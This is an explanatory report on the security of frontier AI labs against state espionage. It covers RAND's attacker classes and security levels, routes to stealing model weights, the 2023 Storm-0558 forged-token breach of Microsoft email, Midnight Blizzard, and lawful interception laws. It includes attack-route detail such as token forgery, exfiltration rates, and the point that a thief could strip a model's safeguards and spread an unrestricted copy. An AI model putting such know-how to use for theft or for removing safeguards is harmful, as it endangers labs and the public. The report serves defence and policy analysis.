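# Security of AI labs against state surveillance and espionage

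## What an AI lab has to protect, and from whom

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Training such a model takes money, chips and know-how that few countries have, and a state that lacks them can try to steal the model. The labs are exposed because they rent computers from cloud providers and their staff use the same email services and telephone networks as everyone else. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email hosted by Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, and read the messages of senior US officials, including a cabinet secretary. A state that can do that may also be able to steal a model from an AI lab.

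### What a lab holds

A lab's most valuable possession is the file containing its *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Frontier weights take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The file sits on servers in a few data centres. Most people who work with a model only need to send it questions and get answers, so a lab can put the file behind an interface that never returns the weights. The weak spots are spare copies, such as backups, snapshots left over from training, or a temporary duplicate that a researcher forgot to delete.

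The file's large size also helps the defender, because *exfiltration*, the moving of stolen data out of the victim's network, takes longer the more data there is. Moving one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. A lab can impose an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data can leave a network per unit of time. At a limit of one megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months, during which somebody may notice. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

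*Algorithmic insights*, the methods and design knowledge behind a model, lack the bulk of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that they reside in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to give one away, and egress limits don't catch such leaks. For example, an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the layout of the network before training begins. Far more people need to know the architecture than need the weights, since researchers want to improve it and engineers want to make it run faster. RAND therefore rates insights as harder to protect than weights, but not impossible. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people or systems hold a whole insight.

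Source code is between the two. It is compact, it contains many insights in working form, and engineers need it every day. Training data are bulky and less exclusive. Developers scrape much of them from the public web or buy them from commercial aggregators, so a thief could often collect the same texts without breaking in.

Plans and staff communications sit in mailboxes, chat services and telephone networks, many of which other companies run. An intelligence service that reads them can learn who has access to the weights, which security gap the lab has not yet closed, and which engineer is in debt or angry with the management. A careless message may well contain an insight too, though reading messages does not yield a model. Even without the content, a service can use *metadata*, the records of who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long, to identify the few people worth approaching.

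### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a weights file avoids the cost of training the model. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The thief also benefits from all the data and insights that went into the model without needing to understand them, and can use it without the lab's supervision. Many safeguards against misuse are in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead this way. That seems overstated for a single theft, and the warning is part of an argument for new protective hardware. Unless the thief also learns how the lab made the model, the lab's next model restores much of the lead.

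A lab's insights are useless to anyone without chips, data and researchers, but a state that has all three can use them in every model it trains from then on.

A thief needs more than the weights to use a stolen model. Nevo and colleagues (2024) list two other requirements, computing power and the model's architecture. They put the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, equal to about 750 words). A spy agency with a few thousand questions would therefore spend very little, but a state that wanted to serve a whole economy would need data centres full of advanced chips. The architecture leaks more easily than the weights, and a specialist might infer it from the structure of the weights file. In practice, the thief must also write or adapt the software that spreads a very large model across many chips, and then keep it running. This would defeat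 most amateurs but barely delay a state with its own AI companies.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

Planning a defence requires a more precise description of the attacker than "a capable state", so Nevo and colleagues defined five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, which describe an attack by the people, time and money behind it. They also defined five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks of the corresponding class. Both scales are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can, and a lab at SL4 meets every SL3 requirement.

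| Class | Resources of one operation | Typical attackers | Some of what the matching level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: standard security products, multifactor sign-in |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: weights on servers only, logging of all sensitive access |
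| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: stringent control of access to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
| OC4 | A hundred people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: isolated storage, output limits built into hardware |
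| OC5 | A thousand people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: a completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

An *insider threat* is harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether recruited, coerced, planted or self-motivated. It is in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures differ. An insider working for a foreign service can draw on its money and patience, and is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation.

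The OC classes rank operations rather than countries. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A lab may face the same state at either level, depending on how badly that state wants the model.

The definitions are also weaker at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminals and insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. In 2024 the team considered SL5 not yet attainable. The scale is nonetheless now widely used. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a scheme for moving a lab from SL3 to SL4 by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name from the top level.

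### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 routes an attacker could take, grouped them into nine categories, and supported the list with hundreds of real cases, most of them from outside AI. A few categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, and undermining or bypassing the system that controls access. Others involve physical entry, suppliers, wiretaps or the recruitment of staff, and the most extreme route is a military takeover of the building.

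The hacking routes depend heavily on *zero-days*, software flaws that are unknown to the software's maker and have no repair when an attacker uses them. A lab with several layers of defence can survive an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty may have one for every layer. The report treats access on that scale as a separate route, feasible mainly for states. Some routes exist only for AI, such as *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This copies much of a model's behaviour without taking the model file.

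The report gives each combination of route and attacker class a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the attacker has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. Two rows show how the scores differ between routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
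| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Social engineering means tricking staff into giving an attacker access, for instance with a false sign-in page. An amateur has roughly even odds of succeeding. Nevo and colleagues also mention a phishing service that defeats common multifactor sign-in for $400 a month. Because all kinds of attackers use social engineering, a defence against it helps against all of them. Physical security keys, which staff plug in to sign in, resist most of it.

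Wiretapping is hardly feasible for amateurs but becomes likely to succeed at OC4, where the attacker can use a state's access to communications networks. Part of that access comes from *lawful interception*, the equipment and procedures that telephone and internet companies use to hand communications to authorities under legal order. A lab can encrypt what it sends but cannot fix security weaknesses in a telephone company's network.

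Cloud services have a comparable weakness. When someone signs in, the provider issues an *access token*, a digital pass that shows a service who the user is and what they may open. The provider signs these passes with a secret called a *signing key*, and anyone who holds the key can forge them. The row for stealing such secrets is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, so the experts gave even an OC5 operation only about even odds. Attackers used a stolen signing key to open the officials' mailboxes in 2023. The victims had done nothing wrong, and a lab whose provider loses a key would be in the same position.

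In the table, no route scores 5 for OC1 or OC2, but two do for OC3, nine for OC4 and twenty, more than half the list, for OC5. Those twenty include every route that works through people: bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation itself approves. By a count of the published table, nine routes are out of reach for everyone below OC4 (the report's text has eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another). A company that has only defended itself against criminals may not have considered these nine.

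### Where the scores come from

The scores are opinions, because there was no record of thefts to base them on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nevo and colleagues knew of one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably, and cited reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in early 2024. These leaks don't show how well a foreign intelligence service would do.

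The team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national security posts in government, six from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialised in insider threats. They scored the routes, raised objections to the draft scores, and debated some of them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the 38 routes. The published scores roughly reflect the middle of the range of opinion and are not calculated averages. The team overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed that similar attackers had already carried it out.

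Expert interviews are a less reliable guide to state attacks, the main concern here, than to ordinary hacking. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed about OC4 and OC5, and about wiretaps, physical entry, suppliers and human spies, which account for most of the difference between a state and a gang. They disagreed even more about defences. Some thought that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts probably underestimated attackers because of secrecy, since interviewees tend to give low scores to techniques they haven't heard of, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

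Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company at SL1. If the attack is aimed at a particular defence, the company is assumed to have that defence. "Success" means getting closer to the weights, even without obtaining them, so a 5 for social engineering does not mean that four attempts in five end with a stolen model. But a state can try again, and five independent attempts with a 30 per cent chance each would have about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

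The scores also describe 2024, and the lowest ones are probably the most outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations and reached the conclusion in their title. They also call for tests against live defenders who can detect and counter an attack, so we don't yet know how far a novice with an agent would get against a lab's security team. Still, the 1s and 2s in the first two columns now look more like minimums.

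### A foreign state and the lab's own

A foreign state and a lab's own state can obtain the same messages, but by different means. A foreign intelligence service has to get in unnoticed, because it is breaking the law of the country where the lab operates, its people risk arrest, and the lab will usually shut them out if it discovers them. The lab's own state can order a telephone company to intercept calls or a cloud provider to hand over a mailbox, and it may be able to forbid either of them to tell the customer. Encryption for which only the lab holds the keys limits what a provider can hand over, but the state can then turn to the lab itself.

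Most of the analysis of state attackers in RAND (2024) assumes a foreign nation trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that defence will be significantly harder than its scores imply for labs in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. For those labs, a high security level against foreign attackers is weak evidence of safety from their own government. A lab with offices or data centres in several countries has to assess this risk in each one.

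The systems that telephone companies and cloud providers build to comply with their own government's orders for data are also worth breaking into for foreign intelligence services. A foreign service that breaks into one can see much of what the home government can see of the lab, without entering the lab's own network.

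## How officials' email was read in 2023, and what it showed about cloud providers

In 2023, attackers read US officials' email by using a Microsoft signing key to make their own access tokens. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. US investigators link it to the Chinese government, which denies any involvement. The most detailed public account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and security executives that investigated major cyber incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations for the review, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims.

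### How the attackers forged their way in

A cloud provider's identity system issues a token after checking the user's password and any second factor. The token typically contains the user's identity, the service it is for and an expiry time, and the identity system signs these contents with a private key. It also publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. When the user opens a mailbox, the mail service uses the published key to check the token's signature. If the signature is valid and the token has not expired, the service opens the mailbox without asking for the password again.

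Strong passwords and physical security keys don't help against a forged token, because they protect the sign-in, which the forger skips. Microsoft's tokens were also *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who presents them.

Microsoft had designed one identity system more than 20 years earlier for consumers, such as people with Hotmail addresses, and later added another, now called Entra, for businesses and governments. Each system had its own signing keys. The attackers held a consumer key from 2016 that should have opened only consumer mailboxes and should have stopped working by 2023.

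The 2016 key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing old consumer keys. Software replaced keys automatically in the business system, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and rarely. In 2021, a manual replacement led to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys after that. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed doing so, and it had no alarm to alert staff when an active key grew old.

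The key opened government mailboxes because Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, did not check that tokens were signed with the right kind of key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces this gap to September 2018, when the company began publishing its consumer and business keys at one shared address. Customers had asked for this so that their applications could work with both kinds of account. Services then had to check that the key matched the kind of account, as well as that the signature was valid. Microsoft documented this requirement but did not add the check to the software libraries its developers used. The Exchange Online developers switched to the shared address in 2022 and assumed that the libraries did all the checking. The service then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for business and government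 mailboxes.

The Board found that the key and the flaw let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered this, and guesses that it did so by trial and error. If the group stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the key did not yet open business mail. An unrelated mistake made it far more useful a year later. A state can keep a stolen key for years in case something like this happens.

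### Six weeks in the mailboxes

The earliest known access was on 15 May 2023, but the group may have started sooner, because Microsoft kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The group could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In all, it got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organisations outside the US included four foreign government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. The group also read mail at three think tanks.

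Its best-known victim was Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce. Her department runs the export controls that limit which advanced AI chips Chinese companies can buy, so her mail would have interested anyone in China planning to train frontier models. The group also read the mail of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing; Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia; and Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee. The Board reports that some of the officials' mailboxes likely contained information about US diplomatic and economic policy towards China, but does not disclose whether any stolen messages dealt with chips. The timing suggests that one purpose was to learn about Secretary of State Antony Blinken's upcoming visit to Beijing. The first State Department accounts in which investigators found the group included those of staff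 preparing the trip.

Sources differ slightly on how many State Department email accounts were breached. The Board's timeline adds up to thirteen. The department knew of six by 19 June and six more between 21 and 24 June, and investigators later found another by examining a server the attackers had rented. India Today NE's *Chinese hackers breached Microsoft, stole more than 60,000 US state department emails* reports a Senate staffer's count of ten, nine of them belonging to people who worked on East Asia and the Pacific. According to the staffer, the attackers also took a list of all the department's email accounts, which would help with later phishing.

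The group read email at only twenty-two organisations, though its key could have opened almost any mailbox. Microsoft believes the group held back to avoid detection, and the Board adds that it probably prioritised valuable and urgent targets. The number of victims therefore reflects the group's choice of targets more than the limits of its access.

### Why the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team saw unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day it received several alerts from a rule it had written itself and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to messages in a mailbox. The team had worked out which applications normally open the department's mail and how they behave, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been harmless.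 The team rated it as a moderate event, investigated anyway, and told Microsoft on Friday 16 June.

Few if any of the other victims could have done this. Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence, which the State Department had bought. Victims would also have needed to analyse the log, which is very large. The Board heard that few organisations did so in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

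The Commerce Department did not have the licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first said that the attackers had entered Commerce's mail on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft could switch on the detailed log for future activity, but it had not collected the earlier records, so Commerce could not fully assess what it had lost. British victims had the same problem, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Collecting the detailed log from the start would have avoided this problem. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reproduced the mail theft using its own tokens and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in that log.

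Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected devices. British investigators followed its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, which turned out to be irrelevant. On 26 June Microsoft realised that the tokens had not come from its own identity system. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft disabled the stolen key two days earlier, a discrepancy the Board does not explain. Once the key stopped working, the group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

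Many victims had to be convinced that Microsoft's warnings were real, and some ignored them as spam. Bacon received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked suspicious, and changed the password without using the link. The FBI reached him a month later and explained that he had done nothing wrong.

### How the key got out

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it to an attacker with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published the explanation it called most probable, though it had no logs of the theft itself. According to this explanation, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a *crash dump*, a snapshot of its memory. Such snapshots should omit secrets, but a timing fault let the key into this one, and Microsoft's scans missed it. Engineers then moved the snapshot from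 an isolated network to a debugging system on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 had taken over the account of an engineer with access to that system.

Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but corrected the public version only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft's leading hypothesis in the correction is still that operational errors let the key leave the secure system and that the group reached it through an engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key.

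Microsoft bases its suspicion on an earlier intrusion. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company, and it believes that Storm-0558 had already infected an engineer's device there. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which worked on the infected device. The group captured a token from the device, used it to pose as the engineer, and was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. This is the only other time Microsoft knows of the group breaking into its network, and the documents it looked for are consistent with the later intrusion, but no direct evidence connects the two.

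Since nobody knows how the group got the key, Microsoft cannot be sure that it has closed that route or that the group took only one key. The company was more confident in July 2023. TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks* quotes its reasoning that the group's switch to other techniques indicated that the group could not use any signing keys. The switch is weak evidence, because a spy service with a second key would have good reason to leave it unused while Microsoft was searching for forged tokens. The Board treated the question of whether other keys were stolen as unresolved.

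### What other cloud providers did differently

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based this partly on a comparison with other providers. Google records the tokens it issues in a database where it can, so a forged token fails even with a valid signature, because it has no matching record. Amazon's cloud authorises each request with a signature that covers only that action, rather than with a bearer token. Oracle gives each customer its own pair of keys, so a stolen key would not give access to other customers' systems.

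These descriptions rely on what the companies told the Board, which did not test their systems. Still, they show that one stolen key does not have to expose every customer's data, and that a lab's exposure depends partly on whose cloud it rents. Google had rebuilt its system after Operation Aurora, a series of break-ins in 2009 at Google and dozens of other companies. Google has since linked Storm-0558 to the group responsible. The Aurora intruders looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their signing keys. By 2023, Microsoft had therefore had 14 years' notice that a well-resourced group wanted signing keys like the one it lost.

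### Russian spies in Microsoft's own mail

While Microsoft was still investigating the key, a different group got into Microsoft executives' mailboxes. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government attributes it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The group started in late November 2023 with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) disclosed the following January that this got the group into an old test account. TechTarget reported that the account did not have multifactor sign-in.

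Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), a guide for other organisations' security teams, describes how the group then reached the mail. The intruders created malicious applications and a new user account, which they used to approve those applications in Microsoft's corporate environment. They then used an old test application to give the new ones a role that allows a program to open mailboxes. The group also sent its traffic through large numbers of home internet connections to make it look ordinary. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, called it "nutty" that a test account could reach executives' email. This was apparently possible because a program meant for testing could still grant permissions in the corporate environment.

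Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Midnight Blizzard had taken emails and attachments from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of legal and security staff. At first, the group was looking for what Microsoft knew about it. On 19 January, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had accessed customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, it disclosed that the group had reached source code repositories and internal systems (ITPro, *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*). The new disclosure did not concern AI systems, but the January statement had said only that Microsoft had no evidence of access early in its investigation, and the part about source code soon proved wrong.

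The stolen mail also contained passwords and other credentials that Microsoft and its customers had emailed each other, and the group used them to break into customers' systems, or tried to. CISA issued emergency directive *ED 24-02* to federal agencies on 2 April 2024 and made it public on 11 April. It ordered the affected agencies to replace any exposed credentials immediately, search their sign-in records for misuse, and work out by 30 April what the stolen correspondence contained. The directive also cites Microsoft's report that the group had increased some of its activity, such as password spraying, as much as tenfold between January and February.

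The directive applied only to civilian federal agencies. CISA (2024) noted that other organisations might also be affected, but it could not order them to act. An AI lab that had emailed a credential to Microsoft would have had to replace it on its own initiative. In July 2024, *Russian hackers infiltrate Veterans Affairs via Microsoft account* (Perez, 2024) reported that Russian state hackers had entered a platform that the Department of Veterans Affairs used on Microsoft's government cloud. This was a customer's system rather than Microsoft's own, though the report alone does not establish that the hackers used stolen emails to get in.

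### What Microsoft changed, and the breaches since

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft disabled the stolen key, fixed how its mail service checked tokens, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring for suspicious tokens. Its updated libraries now check automatically that a key is the right kind for the account. Microsoft also prohibits engineers from moving crash dumps out of the production network. By the time of the Board's report, it had stopped charging extra for detailed security logs, a change that would have helped the Commerce Department most.

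Microsoft launched a broader programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Later that month, Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's systems through an old account of the kind such a programme has to find and remove. Microsoft responded by promising to apply its current security standards to its older systems even where this would disrupt its own business. Rob Joyce, who was a member of the Board and the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant work by Microsoft to clear out outdated technology and strengthen its foundations.

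Customers can do little to check such improvements from outside. The Board recommended that CISA verify each year which protective measures the major providers had adopted and publish the results, including any refusals to answer. The government has since closed the Board, so one fewer body can question providers at length.

Theft of officials' email has continued. Mediafax's *Atac cibernetic masiv al Rusiei asupra mai multor state europene* reports on a Reuters analysis of an operation that compromised at least 284 accounts between September 2024 and March 2026. More than 170 belonged to Ukrainian prosecutors and investigators, at least 67 to the Romanian air force and 27 to the Greek defence staff. Researchers at a group called Ctrl-Alt-Intel found the attackers' activity logs, which makes the evidence unusually direct. They attributed the operation to Fancy Bear, a group associated with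 Russian military intelligence. Other experts doubted this attribution but agreed that the Russian state was involved.

In July 2026 cyber agencies warned about Laundry Bear, another group linked to Russia. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link*, reported that the group had compromised more than ten Western organisations with emails that launch an attack as soon as the recipient views or previews them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This Russian cybercrime campaign can infect a user*, reported that the group exploited a flaw in Zimbra. Many organisations run Zimbra's mail software on their own servers, so leaving Microsoft's cloud does not by itself make email safe.

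The same month, Russian hackers stole the passwords of British Foreign Office staff abroad and of local officials, and got into their email, according to a Telegraph report cited in Anews' *Russian hackers steal log-ins from British officials* (2026). The stolen credentials were on sale on dark web forums, which is more typical of criminals than of spies, and researchers had not found proof that the Russian state was involved.

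Midnight Blizzard has remained active too. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that tricks people into entering a code on a genuine sign-in page. Entering the code approves the attacker's device, and the identity system then issues that device a real token. On 31 July 2026 Microsoft added that it now considers the group a part of Midnight Blizzard that specialises in gaining initial access. Stealing a signing key is rare and difficult, but attackers can get valid tokens more easily by tricking users one at a time.

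### From mailboxes to model weights

A state's ability to read a cabinet secretary's email does not prove that it could also steal a frontier model, but there are reasons to suspect it could. The same companies are involved. OpenAI has trained and run models on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic has used Amazon's and Google's, and Google DeepMind relies on its parent company. In 2023, one identity system also controlled access for a very large number of customers, so a single theft put all of them at risk.

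The attackers could have used the key for more than they did. According to the Board, it would also have worked on other Microsoft applications, and on other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft for sign-in, if they accepted consumer accounts or failed to check which kind of key was used. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the key affected a much wider range of applications than Microsoft had first reported. Neither finding shows that the key would have opened a business customer's storage for large files. A lab's weights would be in more danger if attackers stole a business signing key, or enough access to forge an administrator's token, because an administrator may be able to copy a file, change who can read it, and turn off the alarms. There is no public evidence that Storm-0558 had such a key, but it is hard to rule out because Microsoft could not trace how the first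 key was stolen.

Stolen email can also help an attacker reach a lab's model weights. Midnight Blizzard searched stolen mail for credentials and tried them on customers' systems. If a lab's engineers email passwords to each other or to their cloud provider's support staff, a thief who reads the messages may find one that gives access to more valuable systems.

A mailbox is much harder to protect than a weights file, because its owner must be able to open it from a hotel or an airport. Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its victims so that its connections would look normal. A lab does not need to let anyone open its weights from an unfamiliar network, so it can set its storage to refuse every request that does not come from a few named machines. A forged token then fails unless the attacker also controls one of those machines or can change the setting.

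Misuse should also be easier to recognise with model weights than with email. People and programs open email all day, so the State Department's rule produced false alarms. The servers that run a model load its weights regularly, but they do it predictably and inside the data centre. Large copies sent anywhere else should be rare enough for a person to examine each one. The lab still needs detailed logs and somebody to read them, which most of the victims in 2023 lacked.

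Emails are also much smaller than model weights, so an egress limit protects them less. If the State Department's 60,000 emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they came to about six gigabytes, which could be copied out in a little over 13 hours under a limit of one megabit per second. The attackers had at least six weeks, which would not have been enough to copy a terabyte of weights at that rate.

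Encrypting the stored weights can add protection, because someone who gets into the storage with a forged token cannot use the file without the decryption key. How much this helps depends on where the key is kept. Many customers leave it in a key service run by the same cloud provider, which checks the same kind of token, so one forged token could give an attacker both the file and the key. A lab that keeps the key in separate hardware under its own control avoids this. However, the weights must still be decrypted on the machines that run the model, and an attacker who gets into those machines can take them there.

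The email breaches are good evidence that a state can defeat a cloud provider's identity system, but only partial evidence that it can steal model weights. To steal weights, the attackers would also have needed storage that accepted their token, a way to decrypt the file, and enough time to move it out unnoticed. The 2023 case did not test the defences against these steps. A lab can strengthen all of those defences, but it can do very little to stop its provider from losing a signing key.

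A lab's research has far less of this kind of protection, because engineers need to open their mail, documents and code every day, often from outside the office. Midnight Blizzard got from Microsoft's mailboxes into its source code within a few months, even though Microsoft sells security products to much of the world.

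## Interception of telephone and internet traffic

A state can obtain a lab's messages by ordering the company that carries them to hand them over, copying them as they pass through a cable, or breaking into the carrier's equipment. All of this happens outside the lab's network, so the lab's security team will probably never see it.

### Orders to carriers and providers

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone and broadband carriers to build lawful interception into their networks. When police present a court order, the carrier must be able to isolate one customer's calls, internet traffic and metadata and deliver them without the customer noticing. CALEA also prohibits interception without lawful authorisation, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) points out. It does not require carriers to decrypt what customers have encrypted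 themselves, and it exempts most email and messaging services.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, fills much of that gap for intelligence agencies. It lets them compel US companies, including email and cloud providers, to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. A 2024 amendment extended it to many companies that merely have access to equipment carrying or storing communications, which could include data centre operators. The agencies cannot target an American researcher, but they may collect her messages to a colleague in London if they are targeting the colleague.

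Congress let Section 702 expire at the end of 12 June 2026. The House voted in April to renew it until 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 in June against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Members of both parties wanted to require a warrant before officials could read Americans' messages. Democrats then refused even a short extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, as Grayer, Kim and DeChalus reported in *FISA* (2026).

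Congress had still not renewed the law in late November, but the collection has continued. A special court approves the programme once a year, and its approval of 17 March 2026 is valid for a year even without the statute. The privacy lawyer Elizabeth Goitein argues that applying for a new approval would extend the old one until the court rules, so the collection could continue past March 2027. Some carriers indicated in the spring that they might stop taking part, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

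According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance of Americans*, the court objected to part of the programme because it found that search filters let analysts access Americans' messages without the approval and records that the law requires. The government missed a September deadline for publishing the ruling.

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 goes further on encryption by letting the Home Secretary issue a *technical capability notice*, which orders a company to maintain the ability to hand over communications and can require it to remove encryption it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company must not reveal it. In early 2025, newspapers reported a notice requiring Apple to provide access to the encrypted backups of its users worldwide. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup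 encryption in Britain rather than build that access. In August, US officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new notice covering only British users.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Beijing denies that this compels them to take part in illegal espionage, according to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). The law matters to labs outside China because Chinese state carriers have equipment abroad. US regulators barred China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom from certain services between 2019 and 2022, but a House committee found in August 2026 that all three still had equipment in US data centres. China Mobile's American subsidiary listed sites in 27 facilities, with links to private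 networks that major US technology companies use. China Telecom's American subsidiary kept no traffic records of its own, so its employees could not tell whether the parent company had rerouted traffic. The committee showed that Beijing could spy through these carriers, but not that it has done so.

### Cables, routes and phone signalling

A state can tap a cable and copy a company's data without the company's cooperation. Most traffic between continents travels through undersea fibre-optic cables. Where a cable comes ashore, a splitter can divert a little of the light in each fibre to a second receiver while the traffic continues as usual. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showed that the NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped more than 200 cables. GCHQ stored the content for three days and the metadata for thirty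 so that analysts could search them.

British law now permits bulk interception under warrants that a minister and a judicial commissioner must approve. The NSA gets access to the internet's backbone inside the United States under Section 702. Abroad, it can collect traffic under Executive Order 12333 without going to a court.

A state can also divert internet traffic to its own equipment. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach, and many accept these announcements without checking them. A network that announces someone else's addresses receives some of their traffic and can copy it before passing it on. The House committee counted nearly 109,000 such incidents involving US addresses and Chinese or Hong Kong-linked networks between January 2018 and May 2025. The committee acknowledges that some may have resulted from mistakes or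 poor network management, so the total is an unreliable measure of how often China diverts traffic deliberately.

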